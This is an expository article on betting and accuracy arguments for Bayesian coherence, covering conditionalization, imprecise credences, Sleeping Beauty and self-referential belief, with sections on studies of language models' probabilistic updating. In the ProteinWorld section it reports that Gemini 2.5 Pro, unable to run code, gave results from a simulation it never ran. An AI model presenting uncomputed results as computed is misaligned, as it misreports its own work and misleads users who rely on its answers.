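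The barometer case illustrates the result. For simplicity, this example uses the Brier score and counts only three of the agent's credences: 0.2 in a fall, 0.1 in a fall followed by rain, and the planned 0.6 in rain after a fall. An alternative set of credences is 0.1925, 0.113 and 0.587, in the same order. This set's planned credence follows conditionalization, because 0.113/0.1925 is about 0.587.

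| Outcome | Penalty for the agent | Penalty for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Fall, then rain | 1.6100 | 1.6094 |
| Fall, then no rain | 1.0100 | 1.0094 |
| No fall | 0.0500 | 0.0498 |

The improvements are tiny but certain, and, perhaps surprisingly, the plan hardly changes. Greaves and Wallace would have the agent keep its prior and plan for 0.5, but that combination does not dominate the original, since it does worse if rain follows a fall. The dominance argument shows only that the prior and the plan conflict, and the agent could resolve the conflict by changing either. In this respect, it is more similar than Greaves and Wallace's argument to the Dutch book argument, which also reveals a conflict without showing whether the prior or the plan is at fault.

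Pettigrew and Briggs's argument doesn't rely on expectations, but it must assume that penalties at different times add up. They can allow the agent to care less about its later accuracy than its present accuracy, as long as it cares about both. A sceptic can still reply that only accuracy at each individual time matters, and that someone who was coherent yesterday and is coherent today has done enough. Pettigrew and Briggs say they are not sure how to settle this.

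### Abandoning a plan

Suppose the agent plans to conditionalize but adopts 0.6 after seeing the barometer fall. The bookmaker could not have prepared for this, because he expected the agent to adopt 0.5. Greaves and Wallace's proof doesn't rule out the agent's behavior either, because it evaluates only the plan, and the plan was to conditionalize.

Pettigrew and Briggs think their argument counts against the resulting sequence of credences, but they deny that it requires an agent with a given prior to end up with a credence of 0.5. They compare the case to someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes their mind, and sells them to a friend in the afternoon for slightly less. This person would certainly have had more money if they had done neither, but changing one's mind is not irrational.

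A defender of conditionalization needs a further assumption to reach the stronger conclusion. One option is a principle that Sarah Paul calls diachronic continence, which forbids dropping a plan unless something happens that the planner hadn't allowed for. Another, due to Leitgeb and Pettigrew, is that the agent should choose the new credences with the highest expected accuracy, calculated using its old credences and counting only the possibilities in which E is true. With a strictly proper score this leads to conditionalization, but it assumes that the old credences should still guide the agent, which was the point in doubt. Neither assumption follows from the desire to avoid losses or to be accurate, so an agent could respect both foundations and still depart from conditionalization.

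### Reflection and forgetting

In one common form, Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle requires an agent's current credences to be a weighted average of the credences it might have later. If the agent will become certain of exactly one proposition from a list of mutually exclusive ones, this is equivalent to planning to conditionalize. For any proposition E on the list, only the credences planned for learning E assign E a credence above zero, and they assign it 1, so their weight in the average must equal the current credence in E. The current credence in "A and E" must then equal that weight times the planned credence in A after learning E. Dividing by the current credence in E shows that the planned credence in A equals the current credence in A given E.

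The principle looks much less compelling for an agent that expects to forget. Suppose it rains on 30% of Mondays. An agent sees rain one Monday and is certain that it rained, but knows that in a year it will have forgotten and will have credence 0.3 that it rained that day. Its current credence of 1 is not an average of its possible later credences, since 0.3 is the only one. A bookmaker can sell the agent a ticket that pays a dollar if it rained that Monday, charge a dollar for it, and buy it back a year later for 30 cents. The agent is certain to lose 70 cents. Yet it relied on what it saw on Monday and on the statistics afterwards, and it is hard to see what else it should have done.

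The dominance argument does no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by Pettigrew that extends the argument to every violation of reflection in this form. In this example, a credence of 0.65 at both times has a lower total Brier penalty than a credence of 1 followed by 0.3, with 0.245 instead of 0.49 if it rained and 0.845 instead of 1.09 if it did not. But an agent with a credence of 0.65 at both times would be only 65% confident that it was raining while it watched the rain.

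Expected accuracy gives a more sensible result in this case. Greaves and Wallace compare only plans that assign the same credences wherever the agent will have the same evidence. After a year, the forgetful agent will have the same evidence whether or not it rained, so it needs a single credence for both cases. The best value is 0.3 when judged by the agent's credence of 0.3 on Sunday, before the rain, and 1 when judged by its credence on Monday. The Monday result is a good reason to keep a diary, but not a reason to think the later credence of 0.3 is irrational.

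A sure loss over time can result from either a bad plan for using information or a foreseeable loss of information. The betting and dominance arguments apply equally to both, but only the bad plan seems to be a failure of rationality.

### Bayes' rule in language models

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether language models conditionalize on evidence they receive during a conversation. One of their tasks, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins so that models can't rely on what they learned in training. The prompt gives a prior probability for each of eight proteins, the statistical distribution of each protein's attributes, and the results of up to six experiments. The model must return updated probabilities (the posterior), which the researchers compare with the correct ones. They ran the task 40 times for each model, in five invented worlds.

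Their other task is Twenty Questions, with 40 target animals. The researchers calculated the reference answer from the model's own probabilities for individual questions, such as how likely a given animal is to count as a swimmer. This tests whether the model's overall judgment agrees with its separate judgments, even if those are inaccurate.

None of the five open-weight models updated accurately when it had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. In both tasks, the final probability on the right answer was on average more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. In an example with four proteins, one measurement result was about 29 times as probable for a protein called Xylocorein as for its only serious rival. The correct probabilities were 0.967 and 0.033. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357, so it ranked the two correctly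 but badly underestimated the strength of the evidence.

With reasoning switched on, the same model got this example exactly right, and it matched the ideal Bayesian throughout the simpler version of ProteinWorld. The remaining errors in that version were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off when a model ran out of space. In Twenty Questions, where the model must supply the probabilities itself, reasoning helped less, though Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

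In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the answer has no exact formula, so a solver must approximate it by simulation. Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. The table shows one case with two experimental results.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | With code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
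| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

When the model couldn't run code, it set the problem up correctly, recognised that it needed a simulation, and then reported results from one it had never run. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from average values and ruled out two proteins whose correct combined probability was 0.42. An agent that conditionalizes can never recover from such a mistake, because no evidence can raise a credence of 0. When the model could run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples and came close to the right answer.

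These models seem to conditionalize as a person with a statistics textbook does, by recalling the rule and working through it. That is enough for a problem that states the prior and the other probabilities. Success on such problems is weaker evidence about the beliefs a model already has, especially since probabilities from separate conversations often conflicted in the same study.

Developers can also train models directly to update in a Bayesian way. Qiu and colleagues did this in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), which Filbry and colleagues cite as an example of using fine-tuning for this purpose. Because the trainers supply the Bayesian standard, success would show that a network can learn the rule, but not whether a model would arrive at it under pressure from a scoring rule or a bookmaker.

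### Drifting beliefs

An agent that satisfies reflection cannot expect its credence to rise or fall on average. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should be more confident already. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale when, at every step, the expected value of each later term equals the current one.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested language models for this property by having them answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. The model's earlier answers stay in its context but add no information about the world, so its probabilities for the options should not shift systematically. The researchers read these probabilities directly from the network's output instead of asking the model to state them. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. The drift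 was smaller when the prompt already included five answers that the model had given separately to the same question.

A trader who knows about such drift can expect to profit from it. If a model's probability for an option is 0.5 now and will average 0.6 after a few more answers, the trader can buy tickets at 50 cents and expect to sell them back at 60 cents. The profit is certain only if every possible later probability is above 0.5. Otherwise the trader profits only on average, so a failure of the martingale property need not produce a Dutch book.

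Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to remove the drift. Their loss function compares the model's prediction for an answer a few steps ahead with its prediction for one further ahead, up to six steps. It holds the later prediction fixed and penalises the earlier one for differing from it, so training pulls the early probabilities towards the values they would have settled at. This greatly reduced the drift in both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on three sets of questions.

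The loss does not use the correct answer, and its effects on accuracy and calibration were mixed. On a common-sense test, Llama was 78% accurate when asked directly and 77% accurate after fine-tuning with five earlier answers in the prompt, while its average calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.067. On science questions, the error fell from 0.125 to 0.085 with five earlier answers but rose to 0.194 with one.

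Kim and colleagues describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which it fails to access at the start, but one of their results makes this doubtful. When the original Llama model produced its long run of answers with no earlier ones in the prompt, its most frequent answer was correct on only 50% of the common-sense questions, compared with 78% when it answered once.

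## Beliefs that are ranges and not single numbers

Every argument up to this point assumes that an agent has one exact credence in each claim, but sometimes the evidence seems too limited to justify one. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) describes a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No statistics bear on whether the next object will be toothpaste, and a credence of 0.54 seems no better supported than 0.18 or 0.91. Joyce and others conclude that the agent should have an imprecise credence, which is a range of values such as 0.1 to 0.8. On their view, even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would be wrong to settle on a single number given the same evidence.

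An imprecise credence can also have gaps. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, imagine someone who finds a coin near a factory that makes only coins with a 1/4 or a 3/4 chance of heads. Her credence in heads might consist of only those two numbers.

### Buying and selling prices

An agent whose credence is a range has one price for buying a bet and a higher price for selling it. If a ticket pays one dollar when it rains, an agent whose credence in rain is 0.4 to 0.6 will buy the ticket for less than 40 cents, sell it for more than 60 cents, and otherwise decline to trade. The Dutch book theorem doesn't cover this agent, because the proof assumes that the agent buys and sells at the same price.

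For ranges, the condition comes from the statistician Peter Walley. As Dragonevskiy restates it, a set of ranges avoids sure loss if and only if some coherent set of single credences fits inside all of them. Ranges of 0.4 to 0.6 for rain and 0.3 to 0.5 for no rain meet the condition, because 0.55 and 0.45 fit inside them and add up to 1. Ranges of 0.6 to 0.7 for rain and 0.5 to 0.6 for no rain fail it, because the lowest values already add up to 1.1. A bookmaker can sell that agent the two tickets for just under 60 and 50 cents and make almost 10 cents whether or not it rains.

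If some coherent credences fit inside the ranges, the agent avoids a guaranteed loss, because every trade it accepts is fair or favourable by those credences, and such trades never guarantee a loss. If no coherent credences fit, the ranges form a box that does not touch the coherent region. The construction behind the Dutch book theorem then finds trades that guarantee a loss, using the point of the box nearest to that region in place of the agent's credences.

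The basic betting argument therefore permits ranges, and exact credences are the special case in which every range has zero width. Ranges that avoid sure loss can still be wider than the agent's own bets imply. The agent with ranges of 0.4 to 0.6 for rain and 0.3 to 0.5 for no rain will sell a no-rain ticket for 50 cents. That has the same payoffs as buying a rain ticket for 50 cents, yet the agent says it will pay at most 40 cents for one. Its ranges therefore commit it to 0.5 to 0.6 for rain and 0.4 to 0.5 for no rain. Walley called this tightening the natural extension, and it can be calculated with linear programming.

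Walley's condition does not limit the width of a range. An agent with the range 0 to 1 for every uncertain claim trades only when it cannot lose, so nobody can exploit it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, describe a bookmaker who must post prices before facing a gambler who already knows the outcome. With a single price between 0 and 1, the bookmaker is bound to lose. If the rules allow separate buying and selling prices, the bookmaker can offer to buy at 0 and sell at 1, and will break even. But those prices reveal nothing about the bookmaker's opinion, so the betting argument doesn't prevent an agent from claiming to be more ignorant than it is.

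### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that ranges are irrational because they can lead an agent to pass up a sure gain. Suppose an agent cares only about money and has a credence of 0.1 to 0.8 in some claim H. Someone offers it two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise, while bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent knows from the start that it will be offered both bets and that its opinion of H will not change between them.

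| Choice | Gain if H is true | Gain if H is false | Expected gain across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −$10 | $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| B only | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Accepting A amounts to selling, for $15, a ticket that pays $25 if H is true, and accepting B to buying the same ticket for $10. An agent with an exact credence always accepts at least one bet, since it will sell if its credence is below 0.6 and buy if its credence is above 0.4. For the agent with the range, both prices fall in the gap where it need not trade. If it declines both bets, it gives up the guaranteed $5 it would have made by accepting both. Elga holds that no perfectly rational agent would do this, and he notes that a pair of bets with the same effect exists for any range.

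Some defenders of ranges see nothing wrong with declining both bets, because forgoing a gain is not a loss. The agent finishes where it began, and Walley's condition guarantees no more than that. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that his own decision rule allows both refusals, and Seidenfeld wrote of agents who turn down such bets, "I am sure that cowards may be rational". Elga admits that he has no further argument against people who take this view.

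Whether the defence succeeds depends on why a sure loss is supposed to be wrong. If the fault is ending up poorer than one began, an agent who declines both bets has done nothing wrong. But in money-pump arguments, the fault is ending up worse off than one would have by choosing another available option, and declining both bets is worse than accepting both in every outcome. Ramsey's complaint about choices that depend on how the options are presented also seems to apply, because the agent would certainly accept the two bets as a single package worth $5 but may refuse each of them when they arrive separately.

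### Rules that forbid declining both

Defenders of ranges who agree with Elga that the agent should not decline both bets need a decision rule that forbids this without turning the range back into a number. An agent that bets by the midpoint of its range would accept both bets, but it would also value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. Such an exact price is odd if the evidence is too vague to fix a credence. Another proposal is that declining A narrows the agent's range to 0.6 to 0.8, so the agent then accepts B. Elga objects that this changes an opinion without new evidence. By the same rule, someone who could reasonably have worn either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by choosing the poncho.

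It seems more natural to appeal to planning, since an agent that declines A could resolve then to accept B. Elga compares this agent with one that has the same beliefs but is offered only B. Both care only about money and face the same payoffs, so he thinks rationality cannot require one to accept B while allowing the other to decline it. In his view, a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to the idea that each refusal is permissible alone but the sequence is irrational.

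Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga has not established his conclusion. Elga's objection to plans assumes that only future consequences matter to a choice. Anyone who accepts diachronic continence, the principle that forbids dropping a plan unless something unforeseen happens, already rejects that assumption.

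An agent can also reach the right result by looking ahead, without committing to a plan. Suppose it judges each option by its lowest expected gain across the range. If it has accepted A, adding B raises that figure from −$5 to $5, so it will accept B. If it has declined A, accepting B would lower the figure from zero to −$7.50, so it will decline B. The agent foresees this when deciding on A, so it compares a certain $5 with nothing and accepts both bets. Elga originally listed this worst-case rule among those his argument refutes, but he conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that his argument does not refute it.

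The rule can lead an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, a problem Elga credits Seidenfeld with discovering. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the agent will soon be offered a bet that wins $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails. Its credence in heads is exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth 50 cents. Before the bet, someone offers to tell it whether "heads" has the same truth value as an unrelated claim, in which its credence is 0.1 to 0.8. If they match, its range for heads becomes 0.1 to 0.8, and the bet's lowest expected gain becomes −$1.50. If they differ, the range becomes 0.2 to 0.9, and the lowest expected gain becomes −$1. Since either answer would lead it to decline a bet worth 50 cents, it would pay up to 50 cents not to hear the answer. An agent that has exact credences and conditionalizes never expects free information to make its choices worse.

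### Why no score fits ranges

A score for ranges would assign each range two penalties, one for when the claim is true and one for when it is false. In 2012, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no real-valued, continuous score is strictly proper for ranges. Their proof assumed that an agent with an exact credence chooses by expected score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler removed that assumption and also allowed infinite penalties. They showed that these conditions are inconsistent:

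- The possible belief states include every range between 0 and 1, with its end points.
- The penalty is a number that depends only on the belief state and on whether the claim is true.
- Ranges with nearly the same end points receive nearly the same penalties.
- If an agent counts a belief state as rational on grounds of accuracy, it also counts as rational any state that is at least as accurate whatever the truth.
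- An agent counts its own belief state, and no other, as rational on those grounds.

The last condition, strict immodesty, plays the role of strict propriety. To see the conflict, suppose two different ranges had the same penalty when the claim is true. The one with the lower penalty when the claim is false, or either one if they tie, would be at least as accurate in both cases. An agent with the other range would then have to count it as rational, which strict immodesty forbids. So every range must have its own penalty for the case where the claim is true. But specifying a range takes two numbers, so the ranges fill a triangle, and no continuous function gives every point of a triangle a different number. Exact credences avoid the problem because they lie on a line. Allowing the penalty to jump at a few points doesn't help, because it would have to jump somewhere in every region of the triangle,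 however small.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Schoenfield's theorem for an agent with opinions about one claim and its negation. Schoenfield assumes that scores are real numbers, that they vary continuously across exact credences, though not necessarily across ranges, that certainty in the truth gets the best score, and that no range dominates a coherent exact credence. It follows that for every range, some exact credence scores at least as well whether the claim is true or false, so accuracy can never require an agent to have a range.

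Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's own remedy is to let an agent count other belief states as rational alongside its own. They also assume that dominated states are irrational, that one range is more accurate than another if all its members are closer to the truth, and that widening a range towards the truth never makes it less accurate and widening it away from the truth never makes it more accurate. Some scores satisfy these conditions, but they all give each range the same penalties as some single credence within it. For example, a score could give each range the Brier penalty of its midpoint. Someone who has credence 0.5 after watching a coin land heads in half of many tosses would then score the same as someone who knows nothing about the coin and has the range 0 to 1. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this result and hold that the case for ranges rests on the quality of the evidence, not on accuracy.

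### Other ways to score a range

Joyce denies that a single number can measure the inaccuracy of a range. One way to develop this idea is to give a range a set of penalties, one for each credence in it. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that abandoning numerical penalties would undermine the accuracy arguments for the laws of probability and for conditionalization, which rely on them. Konek instead rejects the idea that one score should suit every situation. He thinks a score also reflects an attitude to risk, and that for every coherent range there is a legitimate score by which that range looks best. This makes ranges permissible, but a trainer who fixes one score will reward only the ranges that suit that score.

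*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet 2025) studies how to get honest reports from forecasters whose beliefs are ranges. It calls a score proper if, under every probability in the forecaster's range, an honest report has an expected score at least as good as any other report's. It proves that such a score must be the same for all reports. Such a score can't be strictly proper, as a forecaster with the range 0 to 1 shows. The report "0 to 1" must have an expected score at least as good as any other report's under every probability, including 0.6. But a forecaster with an exact credence of 0.6 should expect to do strictly better by reporting 0.6.

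Their solution gives the forecaster a share of what the user of the forecast earns by acting on it. The user draws a weight at random, mixes the ends of the reported range in that proportion, and acts on the resulting probability. The forecaster knows how the user will draw the weight but not what it will be. If the forecaster's range is 0.4 to 0.6, it wants the user to act on 0.55 when the weight on the lower end is 1/4, and on 0.45 when the weight is 3/4. Only an honest report gives the right probability for every weight. The result requires that every probability have a unique best action and that the forecaster judge its prospects by the same mixture as the user. A forecaster that considers only the worst case may not report honestly.

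Schervish and colleagues keep an ordinary strictly proper score and ask which single forecasts the forecaster finds acceptable. If a forecast is acceptable whenever it has the best expected score under some probability in the forecaster's set, the acceptable forecasts are exactly that set, even if it has gaps. However, the score applies to each forecast separately, so the forecaster gains nothing by giving a complete list. Under the Brier score, a worst-case reasoner accepts only 0.5 if the range includes it, and otherwise only the end of the range nearest to 0.5. The agent that escaped Elga's argument by looking ahead would therefore report 0.5 and get the same score as an agent with an exact credence of 0.5.

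### Ranges from language models

The betting foundation thus allows an agent to have no basis for a single number, because the agent can still set betting prices that expose it to no sure loss. The standard accuracy foundation pushes agents towards single numbers, since its scores either cannot be strictly proper for ranges or treat each range as equivalent to a single number. Training pushes language models the same way, because the log score used in pretraining and the Brier reward used for forecasting both apply to exact probabilities and so cannot reward a model for honestly reporting a range.

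*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) derives ranges after training instead of training a model to report them, so the training objective does not reward honest width. According to Dragonevskiy, the ranges come from an ensemble of adapters, which are small sets of additional weights fitted to a model. Dragonevskiy also notes that the method doesn't guarantee that the ranges avoid sure loss.

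Dragonevskiy proposes training a language model directly on ranges. A score would reward narrower ranges, while simulated bettors, using questions with known answers, would profit from ranges narrower than the evidence supports. Dragonevskiy conjectures that these pressures would balance when the width of each range matched the model's real uncertainty. This is untested, because the experiments trained models only on single numbers.

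Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's theorem implies that such a scheme cannot make every honest range the uniquely best report on a single question if the penalty depends only on the reported range and the answer, and varies continuously with the range. The incentive to report an honest width would have to come from something else, such as the model's record over many questions.

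## Beliefs about one's own place in time and beliefs that affect what they predict

Both arguments for coherence assume that each credence counts once and that holding it does not affect whether the claim is true. Either assumption can fail. An agent that has lost track of time may hold the same credence on several occasions without knowing how many, and which credence is best, whether judged by scores or by bets, then depends on how one counts the occasions. An agent's confidence in an outcome can also affect whether it happens, and in some such cases the most accurate credences are incoherent.

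### Sleeping Beauty

The standard example of losing track of time is the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, researchers explain their plan to Beauty and put her to sleep. They wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they let her sleep. If it lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is, and the question is what credence she should have in heads.

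Elga argues for 1/3 and David Lewis for 1/2, positions known as thirder and halfer. Thirders often argue that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the awakenings would occur in runs where the coin lands heads. Halfers often argue that Beauty learns nothing new about the coin when she wakes, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake up.

Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, approached the problem with the Brier score. Suppose Beauty has credence x in heads whenever she wakes. If the coin lands heads, she incurs one penalty of (1 − x)². If it lands tails, she incurs a penalty of x² twice, and the result depends on whether one adds the two penalties or averages them:

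expected total = ½(1 − x)² + ½(x² + x²)

expected average = ½(1 − x)² + ½x².

The total is lowest when x is 1/3 and the average when x is 1/2.

| Credence in heads | Expected total penalty | Expected average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

*Sleeping Beauty*, an article on the Alignment Forum, extends this result to every strictly proper score. If credence x in heads receives penalty g₁(x) when heads is true and g₀(x) when it is false, the expected total penalty is ½g₁(x) + g₀(x). This is 1.5 times ⅓g₁(x) + ⅔g₀(x), the penalty that someone with credence 1/3 expects, so it is lowest at x = 1/3 because the score is strictly proper. The expected average penalty is ½g₁(x) + ½g₀(x), which is what someone with credence 1/2 expects, so it is lowest at x = 1/2.

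Betting also requires deciding how to count awakenings. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. If Beauty buys a ticket for p dollars at every awakening, she gains 1 − p on heads and loses 2p on tails, so she breaks even on average when p is 1/3. If she buys only one ticket however often she wakes, she breaks even when p is 1/2. The scores and bets agree because a strictly proper score adds up an agent's regrets over tickets at many prices. Adding the scores across awakenings corresponds to offering Beauty these tickets at every awakening, and averaging them corresponds to offering the tickets at one awakening chosen at random.

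Kierland and Monton consider a reason for each way of counting. Beauty might care about the accuracy of every opinion she holds during the experiment, which favours the total. Or she might care only about her current opinion, and they suggest that the average is her best estimate of its inaccuracy because she doesn't know which awakening this is. They find neither reason decisive and conclude that both credences are permissible.

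The reason for averaging is weaker than it looks, because the calculation gives heads a weight of 1/2, Beauty's credence on Sunday. A thirder who has just woken would give heads a weight of 1/3, which makes the expected penalty of her present opinion lowest at a credence of 1/3. Caring only about one's present opinion therefore favours 1/2 only if 1/2 is already the right weight for heads.

The choice between the two ways of counting also affects whether Beauty should update by conditionalizing. Suppose the researchers tell her that it is Monday. Only one awakening now matters whether the coin landed heads or tails, so both ways of counting recommend a credence of 1/2 in heads. A thirder reaches 1/2 by conditionalizing, since she gave equal credence to heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday, and ruling out the last leaves the other two equal. Lewis gave these possibilities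 credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so conditionalizing takes him to 2/3. Kierland and Monton find 2/3 implausible and think that a halfer should stay at 1/2. They accept that this violates conditionalization, but they consider that rule inappropriate for some cases in which an agent loses information about her place in time.

Kierland and Monton are less willing to accept the thirder's reasoning when the extra opinions belong to someone else. Suppose Beauty sleeps normally, but if the coin lands tails, God creates an exact duplicate of her on a duplicate Earth. Kierland and Monton think that Beauty should then have credence 1/2 in heads, because a believer should try to make her own beliefs accurate, not make them less accurate for the sake of a stranger's. They also point out that, by the thirder's reasoning, 999 duplicates would lower Beauty's credence in heads to 1/1,000. Anyone who gave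 even the slightest credence to the hypothesis that the world splits into a billion copies every second would likewise become almost certain of it just by waiting.

### The price of a bet on waking

A bookmaker can exploit a halfer who always bets at her credences. On Sunday, when everyone agrees that her credence in heads should be 1/2, Beauty pays 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1.50 on tails. At each awakening she pays 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses 75 cents on Sunday's ticket and gains 50 on Monday's. If it lands tails, she gains 75 cents on Sunday's ticket and loses 50 on each of the two waking tickets. Either way, she loses 25 cents overall. A thirder pays only a third of a dollar for each waking ticket, and no Sunday bet combines with those tickets to guarantee a loss.

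Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book of this kind in which the bookmaker knows no more than Beauty. The bookmaker can sleep and wake when she does and offer the same ticket each time. Thirders also face a sure loss if the bookmaker makes the waking offer only on Monday. Beauty would pay 50 cents on Sunday for a one-dollar ticket on heads and two-thirds of a dollar on Monday for a one-dollar ticket on tails, and exactly one ticket would pay out. But the timing of the Monday offer depends on information that Beauty lacks. This is still true if the bookmaker is ignorant too and an accomplice stops him from trading on Tuesday.

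The argument against halfers assumes that a credence of 1/2 implies a price of 50 cents, but in this case whether it does depends on the theory of rational choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an option by what choosing it would bring about. Evidential decision theory evaluates an option by how well things will probably go given that the agent chooses it. Beauty's choice on one day has no effect on her choice on the other, but it is strong evidence of what she chooses then, because she is the same person with the same information on both days.

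In an example from *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a bet offered at each awakening wins $60 on heads and loses $40 on tails. An evidential halfer reasons that if she accepts now and the coin landed tails, she will accept both times and lose $80. She values the bet at ½ × $60 − ½ × $80 = −$10, so she declines. A causal halfer counts only the $40 she would lose by accepting this time, so she values the bet at $10 and accepts.

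The same reasoning gives a fair price for a one-dollar ticket on heads, offered at every awakening.

| Credence in heads | Price for a causal reasoner | Price for an evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50 cents | 33 cents |
| 1/3 | 33 cents | 20 cents |

The evidential thirder counts the extra awakening twice, once in her credence and once in her estimate of the loss. Her price of 20 cents also exposes her to a sure loss. Suppose that on Sunday she buys a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1.20 on heads, and at each awakening she sells a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she gains 60 cents on the ticket she bought and loses 80 on the one she sold. If it lands tails, she loses 60 cents on the ticket she bought and gains 40 on the two she sold, so she loses 20 cents either way.

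Frank Arntzenius observed that halfers could avoid the Dutch book by adopting evidential decision theory, and Briggs argued in 2010 that the betting argument supports thirders only if causal decision theory is correct. But Conitzer (2017) argues in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that, in a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, evidential reasoners accept a sure loss whether they are halfers or thirders. If he is right, combining causal decision theory with a credence of 1/3 is the safest way to avoid Dutch books.

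That argument about belief is still indirect, because a price of 33 cents could come from either credence. An observer who sees Beauty's bets can't infer her credence without knowing how she makes decisions. Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory makes the decision rule central. It extends an approach for identical agents to agents that differ. He defends it on practical grounds, arguing that following it brings certain gains, without claiming that it is the ideal theory.

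### A claim that is true only if the agent doubts it

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that rationality can require incoherence. He used a case in which a claim Q is true exactly when the agent's credence in Q is below one half. In one version of the case, Alice wants a promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she lacks confidence, and she is hopeless at pretending. She will get the promotion exactly when her credence that she will get it is below one half.

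Let x be the agent's credence in Q and y its credence in not-Q. If x is below one half, Q is true and the total Brier penalty is (1 − x)² + y², which is always more than 0.25. If x is one half or more, Q is false and the penalty is x² + (1 − y)². The second penalty is lowest when x is 0.5 and y is 1, where it equals 0.25. The most accurate credences therefore add up to 1.5. Coherent credences add up to 1, and the most accurate of these are 0.5 in each claim, with a penalty of 0.5.

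The dominance theorem is still true. Credences of 0.25 in Q and 0.75 in not-Q have a lower penalty than credences of 0.5 and 1, whether Q is true (1.125 against 1.25) or false (0.125 against 0.25). But an agent that adopted them would make Q true, and its penalty would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. Dominance is a poor guide whenever the choice affects the outcome. For example, a student may prefer not to have studied whether she passes or fails, but she still has a good reason to study because studying makes her more likely to pass.

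The betting argument also has a problem, because a bookmaker who knows the agent's credence in Q also knows whether Q is true. Campbell-Moore (2016) explains in *Self-Referential Probability* that every credence x in Q leads to a sure loss. If x is one half or more, the bookmaker sells the agent a worthless ticket on Q for x dollars. If x is lower, he buys a ticket from the agent for x dollars and collects a dollar. Coherence does not prevent the loss, so the converse of the Dutch book theorem fails here.

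Caie responded that an agent in this position should minimise its losses. The credences that do so depend on the bets one considers. The table gives the agent's losses when the bookmaker trades one-dollar tickets and chooses the side that doesn't cost him money.

| Credences in Q and not-Q | Ticket on Q | Ticket on not-Q | Buying both tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 50 cents | 0 | 50 cents |
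| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50 cents | 50 cents | 0 |

Caie's incoherent credences do best on each ticket taken alone, but they do worse if the agent buys both tickets, because it pays $1.50 for a pair that returns $1. Campbell-Moore proves that no credences minimise the losses on both single tickets and on the pair. If the bookmaker can choose whether to buy or sell each ticket, however, he can make $1 from the coherent agent by selling it a ticket on Q and buying one on not-Q, but only 50 cents from the incoherent agent. The betting argument then also supports Caie's incoherent credences, but this again depends on a choice about how to count losses. For a more complicated claim of the same kind, Campbell-Moore shows that minimising the average loss on single tickets and minimising the largest one require different credences.

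She recommends rejecting Caie's version of both arguments. She shows that if accuracy depends on what happens once an agent adopts its credences, some claims can require the agent to have negative credences, to give different credences to logically equivalent sentences, or to be wrong about its own credences. The requirements also vary with the choice of score. She proposes instead that an agent evaluate credences using the ones it currently has, and that it not bet at its credences in such cases. She also thinks such claims support imprecise credences, because a theory of what makes sentences about an agent's own probabilities true extends more easily to an agent that has them. Bowen's *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (2021) argues that the rational response to a claim like Q is to suspend judgment.

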